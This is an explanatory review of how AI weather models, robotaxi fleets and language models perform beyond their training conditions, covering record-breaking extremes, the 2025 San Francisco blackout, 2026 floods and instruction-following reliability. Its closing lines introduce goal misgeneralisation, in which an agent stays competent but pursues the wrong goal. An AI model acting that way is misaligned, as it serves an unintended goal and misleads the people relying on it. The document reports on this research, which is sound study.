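The most direct way to test extrapolation is to remove extreme events from a model's training data and then have it forecast one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. They trained one version on the full ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes on the hurricane scale. Other versions lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

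All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, because cyclones cover only a tiny part of the Earth's surface. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Training on many weaker cyclones did not enable it to predict how much further a storm could intensify.

The versions trained without strong storms in one ocean basin gave a more hopeful result. Sun and colleagues report that the model showed promise in using what it learned from strong storms in one region to forecast them in another. For example, a version trained without strong Atlantic storms had no Category 5 Atlantic hurricanes in its training data, but the data did include similar storms in the Pacific.

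Because the researchers controlled the training data, they could attribute the failure to the missing storms more confidently than they could have from past forecasts. However, they tested only one model and one kind of event, and FourCastNet gives a single forecast without probabilities. An older, simpler experiment had a similar result. According to Messori and colleagues, Scher and Messori (2019) trained a neural network on the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. The network reproduced the motion almost perfectly when it had seen all of it in training, but performed very poorly on any part left out.

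### The Dubai storm of 2024

On 16 April 2024, the United Arab Emirates had its heaviest recorded rain. The wettest station measured 259.5 mm in 24 hours, and Dubai Airport had 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines three learned models' forecasts of the storm. The rainfall was about twice the highest value for the region in the training data. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, still predicted it up to eight days ahead.

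The researchers attribute this to storms with similar dynamics in other parts of the world. They call it translocation, in which the model applies a pattern it learned in one place to another place where that pattern has never occurred. Translocation resembles extrapolation, but extrapolation involves a pattern that appears nowhere in the training data.

One storm is not enough to establish the explanation, because the researchers identified the similar events after they knew the forecast had succeeded. Confirming it would require removing those events from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the forecast got worse. The cyclone experiment was close to such a test, since it removed strong storms from one basin and left them in the others. Its results agree with the explanation, but they concern a different model and a different type of storm.

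### A benchmark of local records

It is hard to generalise from individual storms, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every local record in 2018 and 2020 for *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each ERA5 land cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017. Any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one cell at one time, so a week-long heatwave over a large area contributes many records.

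The study compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for day-to-day operation. It measured accuracy by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate than HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all the learned models were more accurate on wind at nearly all lead times. In record-breaking cases, however, HRES had lower errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest at the shortest lead times. Results for 2018 were similar.

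The learned models predicted too few records, and the ones they did predict were too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on the forecasts. For example, if a model's forecasts never go much above a local record of 38 °C, its error is about 1 °C when the temperature reaches 39 °C and about 4 °C when it reaches 42 °C. HRES's errors on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and it only slightly underestimated heat and wind records broken by a large margin.

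The learned models also tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they share training data, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell can favour models that predict records too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by selecting cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate. They also counted false alarms over all days and found that HRES produced fewer than GraphCast for any given share of records correctly forecast.

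The study's choice of reference data is more open to dispute. It judged the main learned models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere from which each HRES forecast starts. This is standard practice, intended to avoid penalising a model for differences between datasets. However, the choice of dataset also affects which events count as records. Using the HRES analysis to identify wind records in 2020 raised the count from 53,345 to 338,235, with the same historical limits. When the researchers repeated the comparison using the HRES analysis to judge both HRES and the operational learned models, HRES was again more accurate.

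### How a mean can hide a likely record

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) criticises the benchmark for comparing two different types of forecast. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it shows one way the weather might develop.

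Suppose a city's record is 40 °C. There is a 60 percent chance that hot air stays over the city and the temperature reaches 42, and a 40 percent chance that a cold front arrives early and holds it to 34. The mean is

0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 34 = 38.8 °C

If a day has a 60% chance of reaching a record 42 degrees and a 40% chance of reaching 34, a model that forecasts the mean, 38.8, has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 3.2² + 0.4 × 4.8² = 15.36. A forecast of 42 has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 8² = 25.6. Training on squared error therefore favours 38.8, which matches neither possible outcome and is below the existing record, even though a new record is more likely than not. Over 100 such days, a model that forecasts the mean would predict no records, while about 60 would occur. A physical model that reproduced the two outcomes in the right proportions would predict about 60 records, about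 36 of them on the right days.

This can explain why the learned models predicted too few records, but it is a less convincing explanation of their larger errors on record days. In the example, the mean is always 3.2 degrees too low on those days. A physical run that is an independent draw from the same possibilities is exactly right 60 percent of the time and 8 degrees too low otherwise, so its average shortfall is also 3.2 degrees. However, its root mean square error is 5.1 degrees, compared with 3.2 for the mean. In general, if the possible outcomes have mean μ and variance σ², and the actual outcome is y, the expected squared error is (y − μ)² for the mean and (y − μ)² + σ² for a random run. A perfect forecast of the mean should therefore have a lower squared error than a random physical run even on record days, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite.

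HRES must have had some other advantage on those days. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days in 2022, HRES was higher than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80 percent of the time, whereas a random run would be higher about half the time. One possible source of the advantage is the reference data, since HRES and the analysis used to judge it come from the same forecasting system and have the same fine grid. The size of the gap at short lead times also fits this explanation better, because the possible outcomes have had little time to diverge by then and their mean should be close to any single run.

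Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, re-evaluated the 2020 forecasts to test how the reference data affected the results, comparing every model with the same dataset on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had lower errors than HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors when the reference was its own analysis. The ranking for temperature therefore depends on which estimate of past weather is used as the reference. For wind, HRES had lower errors than the AI models on observed records with either dataset.

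They also question whether errors that grow with the margin of a record are evidence of a cap. Some growth is unavoidable, because selecting days on which the temperature far exceeded the record also selects days on which it exceeded what even an ideal forecaster would have expected. But the same selection affects HRES, a physical model, and its errors grew much less in the original study. A real limit in the learned models may explain part of the difference, although the mismatch in reference data makes it hard to say how much.

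### Ensemble forecasts of record heat

An ensemble avoids hiding the record because it contains many forecasts for the same moment. In the example above, about 60 of 100 members would forecast 42 °C, so a user would see a 60 percent chance of a record even though the members averaged 38.8 °C. Newer learned models produce ensembles directly. Zhang and colleagues did not test these models, but expected them to have similar difficulties with records because they learn from the same historical data.

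Wessel and colleagues tested two AI weather models, Google's WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN) and WeatherGen, the operational version of an earlier ensemble model called GenCast. They compared these with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and a corrected version of that ensemble. They judged forecasts of 2022 temperatures over land, up to five days ahead, against the HRES analysis. The correction, a standard technique called ensemble model output statistics, uses past errors (here from 2018 and 2019) to adjust the average and spread of new forecasts at each location.

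The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record is broken and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance and the record is broken, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The table shows the results for record heat. The ranges in the second column cover lead times from 12 to 120 hours, and the other two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

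| System | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble | Records observed for each one expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

In 39 to 45 percent of the record cases, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble predicted. Some members may still have predicted a new record, but a user would have had no indication of how hot it would become. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature exceeded every member's forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the learned models gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the one observed.

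Statistical correction removed most of this weakness, so much of it came from bias and too little spread. The corrected physics-based ensemble still performed worse than the learned ones. A low share of missed records can mislead, as the last column shows. The corrected ensemble predicted considerably more records than occurred, which makes any one record less likely to fall outside its range. The probabilities from the two learned models matched the actual number of records much better.

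The results again depended on the reference dataset. ERA5 shows 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 and the HRES analysis shows 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Judged against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records in forecasts for midnight Universal Time. The researchers therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10 percent three days ahead and by 19 percent three and a half days ahead, when it was daytime over most land. Yet 50 to 52 percent of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based one. A forecast for a grid cell many kilometres wide can easily miss the local peak that a city preparing for a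 heatwave needs to know about.

The study covers one year and one variable. ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble, so the comparison does not describe its current system. Wessel and colleagues claim only that any limits on how far learned models can extrapolate did not make their probabilities for record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. Their main score combines the probability of a record with its predicted severity. Judged against ERA5, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better than ECMWF's for heat and 34 to 41 percent better for cold at two days ahead. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2 to 10 percent for heat and 9 to 17 percent for cold. For wind, three of the four did 16 to 19 percent better at two days, while the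 other, a small version of GenCast, did 29 percent worse. WeatherNext 2 and one other model also did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at ten days on wind speeds far above the old records.

A model could score better overall without better forecasting the records that occurred. About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat, two days ahead, came from cases in which no record fell. It gave lower probabilities to records that did not occur, which is useful because people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. When a heat record did fall, its forecasts were slightly worse than those of the physics-based ensemble on a measure of the whole range of predicted temperatures. For extreme cold, the learned ensembles did better on the events that occurred. There is little evidence about records broken by the largest margins. Only 28 heat cases in the year exceeded the old record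 by more than twice the usual variation in the monthly maximum, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.

### Better storm tracks, weaker winds

Temperature varies smoothly over large areas, which makes it easier to forecast than the winds near the centre of a storm. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated learned ensembles on tropical cyclones. They used 41 of their 53 storms from 2025, keeping only those for which every system had enough ensemble members with an identifiable cyclone. For about 90 percent of those 41 storms, the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave more probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's ensemble did. The operational GenCast did so for 78 percent. The learned models were also better at locating the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure around the storm.

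Both learned models still underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference on average. An evacuation planner relying on the learned models could therefore have a better idea of where a storm will arrive but a worse idea of how much damage it will do.

The models' winds may be too weak because of the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds in cyclones, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would also make storms too weak. Developers had further trained both models on the HRES analysis, which contains stronger winds, but the strength of the predicted storms remained close to ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original training data still influence the models, although their comparison cannot prove it. Both models largely preserved the tendency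 of deeper storms to have stronger winds, with rank correlations between pressure and wind of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the HRES analysis.

Learned models also predicted the position of other events better than their strength. Messori and colleagues recount that three learned models matched an American physics-based model on Hurricane Helene's track but made its low-level winds too weak. In the rainstorm that hit the Chinese province of Henan in July 2021, GraphCast located the rain better than ECMWF's model but predicted too little of it. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and temperatures fell more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Learned models predicted the front's arrival better three to four days ahead but did not reproduce the sharp change at its edge. Researchers who studied the front speculated that the models had learned the usual speed of such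 fronts. If so, the models could have been right about the timing because the front moved at an ordinary speed.

Combining AI and physics-based models can work well because they have different weaknesses. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, one group used Pangu-Weather to predict the large-scale weather and a physics-based regional model to fill in the detail. This combination gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model supplied the large-scale weather.

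### Is a local record out-of-distribution for a global model?

Zhang and colleagues treat every record in their benchmark as out-of-distribution, because at least one variable is outside its range in the training data for that place and month. This rule is clear, but it includes many values that are common in other months or places. A town's first 16 °C day in January is a January heat record, even if the town passes 16 °C on most days in May. A temperature of 40 °C is extraordinary in London but common in Phoenix. A global model learns from all these places and months together, so the record value is often already in its training data.

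The combination of temperature and place may still be new. London differs from Phoenix in its latitude, soil, humidity and distance from the sea, and these differences could lead a model to predict a lower temperature. The soft cap in the deterministic forecasts, if it is real, would mean that the models relied too much on what was normal for each place. The Dubai forecasts and the cyclone experiment suggest that this reliance has limits, and that a model can apply what it learned elsewhere when the physical situation is similar enough. There is no agreed measure of how similar it has to be.

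A local record is out-of-distribution for the local climate, but it may not be for a global model, whose training data may include similar events elsewhere. Good forecasts of record heat in 2022 are strong evidence that learned ensembles can handle many local records. They are weaker evidence that the ensembles can forecast a record heatwave in the world's hottest desert or a cyclone stronger than any on record, because the training data contain no comparable event from anywhere else. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) creates artificial storms of this kind by slightly altering the starting conditions of real ones.

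In their review of the published literature, Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models remain best for forecasting record-breaking events and the magnitude of very intense ones. However, only a handful of their 73 studies deal with records explicitly, and nearly all the evaluations of records used deterministic models. Their formal review also excluded preprints, where the favourable results on AI ensembles have appeared. For heat, those results are strong enough to reject the general claim that AI models cannot forecast a local record. The evidence that AI models underestimate the strongest events is more consistent for peak wind and heavy rain. It is still unknown whether today's ensembles could forecast an event with no counterpart anywhere in their training data. Wessel and colleagues suggest testing this by removing extreme events from the training data and retraining,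 as the cyclone experiment did with a much earlier model and a single forecast for each storm.

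## What did driverless cars do in a blackout and in floods?

A driverless car has to act on its own outputs within seconds, whereas forecasters can compare a weather model's output with other forecasts before anyone relies on it. There is also less evidence about driverless cars in disasters than there is about weather models. Only a few cases of a disaster affecting a large fleet are publicly known, mostly from company filings, recall documents and news reports. The best documented involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

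### The San Francisco blackout, hour by hour

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, according to LexisNexis' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account of what its cars did in answers filed on 30 January with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that issue its permits. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point.

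The fleet detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon. For the next five hours the cars handled them without notable trouble, and Waymo kept carrying passengers. At about 3 pm the company began calling some cars back to the depot, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars to remote staff rose far above their usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them in. Service resumed the next day, except in the few areas still without power. The filing gives no reason for the five-hour gap before requests surged.

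Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages in the area between noon and 11 pm. The Commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, so people had to retrieve a car by hand in at most 63 cases, and some of those cars were already out of the way of traffic. Waymo cautions that some stoppages were caused by congestion, erratic driving by other people, or routine events such as a crowded merge, rather than by dark signals. It also notes that, without reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received.

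The 96 percent figure covers how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that blocked a lane for half an hour and then drove away counts the same as one that waited two minutes. Counting each stop as two minutes, they total at least 53 hours. The Commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted before Waymo took corrective action, but the reply gives no typical or longest duration.

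In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie says the city heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles during the blackout, and that he called the company's chief executive to ask that the cars be taken off the road immediately. Waymo told the Commission that it could not speculate about what first responders had experienced, but that it knew of two cars they had moved by hand. Both statements can be true, because a stopped car can delay a fire engine even if nobody gets out to move it.

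### A rule that worked and a queue that did not

The cars already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and Waymo reported that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stoppages had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no stoppage. The cars detected the unusual condition and mostly behaved correctly in it.

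The trouble came from the confirmation checks, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adjusted to the size of its fleet. The remote staff do not steer the car. They look at the situation and send advice, and the car waits until it has an answer. The load on them is roughly

requests per hour = cars × dark signals met per car per hour × share of signals that prompt a request

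Suppose 400 cars each meet four dark signals an hour and ask for help with one in ten of them. They send 160 requests an hour, and a team that can answer 200 keeps up. With 800 cars, the same team receives 320 requests an hour, so 120 are still unanswered after the first hour. A car that sends a request at that point waits 36 minutes. Waymo has published neither its staffing nor its request rate, so the real figures may be quite different.

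Waiting cars also slow the traffic around them, which can cause further stops. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in photographs from that evening. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car that still cannot move because the car in front of it is waiting for its own answer. Smith had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning such requests elsewhere in the industry, and he suggested that they could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

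Smith wrote most of his comment before Waymo had explained the delays, and he considered other causes. The blackout may have cut the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to receive advice. Other specialists told Axios that they suspected this too. Or the staff may have sent advice that the cars' software rejected as unsafe. In its later accounts, Waymo mentions only the volume of requests. Nothing published so far contradicts that explanation, although lost connections could still have contributed in places.

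Waymo told the Commission that a sudden increase in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, and that staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In December, the alert would presumably have gone off at around 5 pm, because requests had been normal until then. Marking the region could have helped from noon, if someone had recognised that the outage was large. Neither measure would help a car that had lost its connection before the message reached it.

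Smith also questions how engineers should classify a car that waits in this way. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the operational design domain, grades automation by level, and a level 4 system must reach a safe state without human help. Smith says level 3 is arguably a better description of a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. For years he has urged that the standard set a minimum for what counts as a safe state.

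### The Baidu stoppage in Wuhan

Lost connections are also a suspected cause of the other mass stoppage. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer puts the number of cars at 100 or more. The police reported no injuries, but local media described passengers who stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

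Nobody has confirmed the cause. The police spoke only of a "system failure" and continued to investigate. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report of 23 July carried by The Straits Times, noted that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 a hundred days after the event, attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. According to this article, the break triggered the cars' fallback, which was to stop where they were, and several following drivers ran into the back of stationary cars on the city's ring roads. *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường, Trung Quốc dừng cấp phép*, a report by the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, claims instead that a Baidu engineer had ordered about 200 cars to stop in order to collect data,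 but it relies on an unnamed source, which is weak support for so specific a claim.

The two accounts give different triggers, but in both, a single event on the company's side stopped many cars at once. None of the reports mentions a storm, a power cut or anything else unusual on the roads. Wuhan therefore differs from San Francisco, where conditions on the roads changed and the fleet's support could not keep up. Testing each car separately on ordinary streets would probably not reveal either weakness.

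Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and resumed after an industry-wide safety review that ended in late June. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that Apollo Go was back in service in three districts of Wuhan by 3 August. A draft compulsory national standard, completed in June, would require a car's onboard system to handle the situation when communication is unstable or remote help fails. If the lost-connection account is right, the cars in Wuhan did respond on their own, but poorly, by stopping dead on a ring road.

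### Floods in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco

An operator with enough warning of a flood can keep its driverless cars off the road. A car already on the road has to detect deep water and decide to stop or turn back. In the 2026 floods, failures occurred at more than one of these steps.

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas (The Next Web, 2026), where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Floodwater then carried it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

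The car had detected the water and classed it as possibly impassable, although it may not have known the depth. According to the recall report, the defect was in the car's response. On faster roads, it may slow down but not stop. Slowing is reasonable when the depth is unknown, if the car uses the extra time to learn more and can still turn back. If it drives in anyway, a lower speed does little to keep it from floating. Waymo has not explained why this happens only on faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping there is also dangerous, as the collisions reported from Wuhan suggest.

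Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, since they ran the same driving system. Copies of one system are likely to repeat the same mistake on a flooded road, while human drivers will make different choices and most of them may turn around.

On the day of the incident, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and altered the cars' maps to keep them off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This immediate remedy in effect narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive, but did not fix the fault in how they respond to water. The regulator's letter of 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), still listed the final remedy as under development.

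These restrictions protect a car only if the operator knows in time where the water will be. On 20 May, a month after they took effect, Rachael Knudsen of the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* was riding in a Waymo car that tried several times to get through flooded streets in Atlanta and finally left her stranded. Video showed another car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. The published accounts do not make clear whether the restrictions came into force too late or did not apply to those streets. The recall concerned faster roads, so it may not have covered a car on a slower street.

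Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin because of the incidents and forecasts of more heavy rain. It told AccuWeather that it follows forecasts, alerts and live weather conditions, and that it was adding software safeguards and limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur.

Central San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain on 18 November, the most for that date since 1918 and close to the 66 mm it usually gets in all of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. It suspended the service shortly after 11 am, but at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets, according to the mayor. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and remote staff got it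 into the right-hand lane only after half an hour of failed attempts.

Some of these cars made the opposite mistake to the one in San Antonio. Videos in Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) show one car stationary in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers steer around it, and another that stopped in the road and told its rider to stay inside. Stopping for water is safer than driving into a creek, but a car that stops late can end up in the water or block traffic. Waymo has not published enough about its software changes to show whether it made its cars more cautious after San Antonio and so replaced one error with the other.

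Waymo also acted too late on 18 November. It responded only partly to the forecast, and did not fully pause service until the streets had begun to flood. With more storms and unusually high tides on the way, it acted sooner the next time. After several days of talks with the mayor, the company announced a pause on Sunday 22 November and took its cars off the road at 4 am on Monday, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The early pause prevented a repeat of the earlier problems but left the city without the service at the start of Thanksgiving week. It is evidence that the company had become better at deciding when not to drive, though the cars' ability to cope with water remains as uncertain as before.

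### How far does a repair carry over?

An operator can test a repair on the incident that prompted it, but it is harder to establish whether the repair will cover the next one, which will differ in its details. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones is an unusually well-recorded example.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on six occasions, five of them on one day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The measures taken after Phoenix had dealt with closures that a planner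 could enter on a map in advance, and they evidently did not prevent the Bay Area incidents.

The next repair was much broader. In June, Waymo updated the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles so that they would recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. In November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it shows that its corrections work, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. The DMV noted that the incidents had occurred despite the corrective actions after May. Waymo replied that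 the construction-zone encounters had involved no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets as well.

This record shows that the June repair did not cover every closure of a broadly similar kind. The repair may still have lowered the failure rate, but nobody outside the company can work that out without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly in the four and a half months they drove on freeways between the repair and the restriction. Engineers can replay the seven Bay Area entries and confirm that the new software avoids all of them. But underspecification applies here too, because many versions of the software might pass that replay and still behave differently at a closure with another arrangement of cones.

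After the restriction, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for junctions where a person directs traffic. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company had already updated its cars' response to hand signals earlier in November, after a collision that involved an officer directing traffic. Police had also directed traffic by hand at some junctions when San Francisco's signals failed in December 2025. Waymo's repairs after that blackout dealt with dark signals and the requests they triggered, but its cars still had a weakness in handling junctions directed by a person eleven months later.

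### Should regulators demand proof for an earthquake?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argued in LexisNexis that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators would be derelict not to require some sort of proof that it can handle an earthquake. He also wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials to take part. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules on remote operations, with backup for catastrophic failures. Both think operators should have to meet additional permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

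Waymo, by contrast, thinks the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission to address in its rulemaking. It told the Commission that the blackout was a "novel challenge", that its cars recognised dead traffic signals and handled them successfully in the vast majority of cases, and that it had already found improvements to keep large power cuts from affecting the fleet this way again. It also described a team of incident managers on duty around the clock, with more than 100 specialists on call.

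Part of the disagreement is over whether the blackout was novel. Cummings objected that it was "not an edge case", since California often loses power, and Smith called the conditions unusual but foreseeable. Waymo can fairly reply that no operator had ever before had more than 800 driverless cars in a blackout of this size. But an unprecedented event can have a predictable effect. Waymo presumably knew, at least roughly, how many cars it had on the road, how often they sent requests about dark signals and how many requests its staff could answer. It could have worked out from these figures, long before December, that a large outage might overwhelm the staff. Predicting the traffic jams in detail would have been much harder.

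The other part is how much the blackout can tell us about an earthquake. The improvements Waymo listed are good reason to expect that another power cut of the same size would go better. But an earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, put rubble in the road and keep retrieval crews from reaching the cars. Marking a region as blacked out reduces requests for remote help with dead traffic signals, but not with rubble. In December, Waymo's own facilities lost power even though two thirds of the city still had it. Smith and a colleague, the law professor Matthew Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the cars. Versions of most of these problems have since occurred in San Francisco or, if the unconfirmed account is right, in Wuhan.

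Koopman's demand is hard to meet because nobody can prove in advance how a fleet will behave in an earthquake. The streets, the damage and the behaviour of other drivers will all be partly unknown. But an operator can test parts of the problem. It can cut the connection to a group of cars and observe where they stop, send its remote staff as many simulated requests as a blackout would produce, and rehearse with the fire department how to move cars that no longer respond. Failing such a test would be strong evidence that a fleet isn't ready, while passing it would rule out only the failures the test included. China's draft standard takes this narrower approach, setting a requirement for lost communication without trying to describe a whole disaster.

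Waymo's handling of the November storms gives some support to its claim that it learns from such events. Lurie had complained after the blackout that the company was not in close enough touch with the city, and a year later Waymo and the city talked for days before the cars left the streets. The 23 November pause relied on a weather forecast, though, and an earthquake comes with seconds of warning at most, so it would catch the cars wherever they were, many with passengers inside.

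## How do language models and agents behave outside the conditions of their tests?

After the floods of 2026, Waymo could narrow the range of conditions in which its cars drive. Developers of a general-purpose language model have no comparable set of defined conditions to narrow, because people ask it questions on any subject and the limits of its training data are often unclear.

### What counts as new for a language model

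A question can be new to a language model even when its subject is familiar. Thousands of web pages describe floods, so a model has learned a good deal about them, but its training text cannot contain a warning issued ten minutes ago. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) describes a test of a preparedness assistant in Tucson, Arizona, during a live flash flood warning. A baseline version, which received only the season and the current conditions, stated that there were no active alerts, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

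Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model follows an instruction. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with reliability, the share of instructions for which a model gets all ten variants right. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 scored 96 percent for accuracy and 88 percent for reliability, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83.1 and 40 percent. If GPT-5 had failed on 4 percent of variants at random, its reliability would have been only about 66 percent. Its score of 88 percent suggests that its failures cluster on particular instructions.

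A model's behaviour can also change when it moves from giving single answers to working independently for months, or from tests to real use, even when every topic is familiar.

### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

An agent (a system that takes actions as well as giving answers) may become incompetent in a new setting. It may also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

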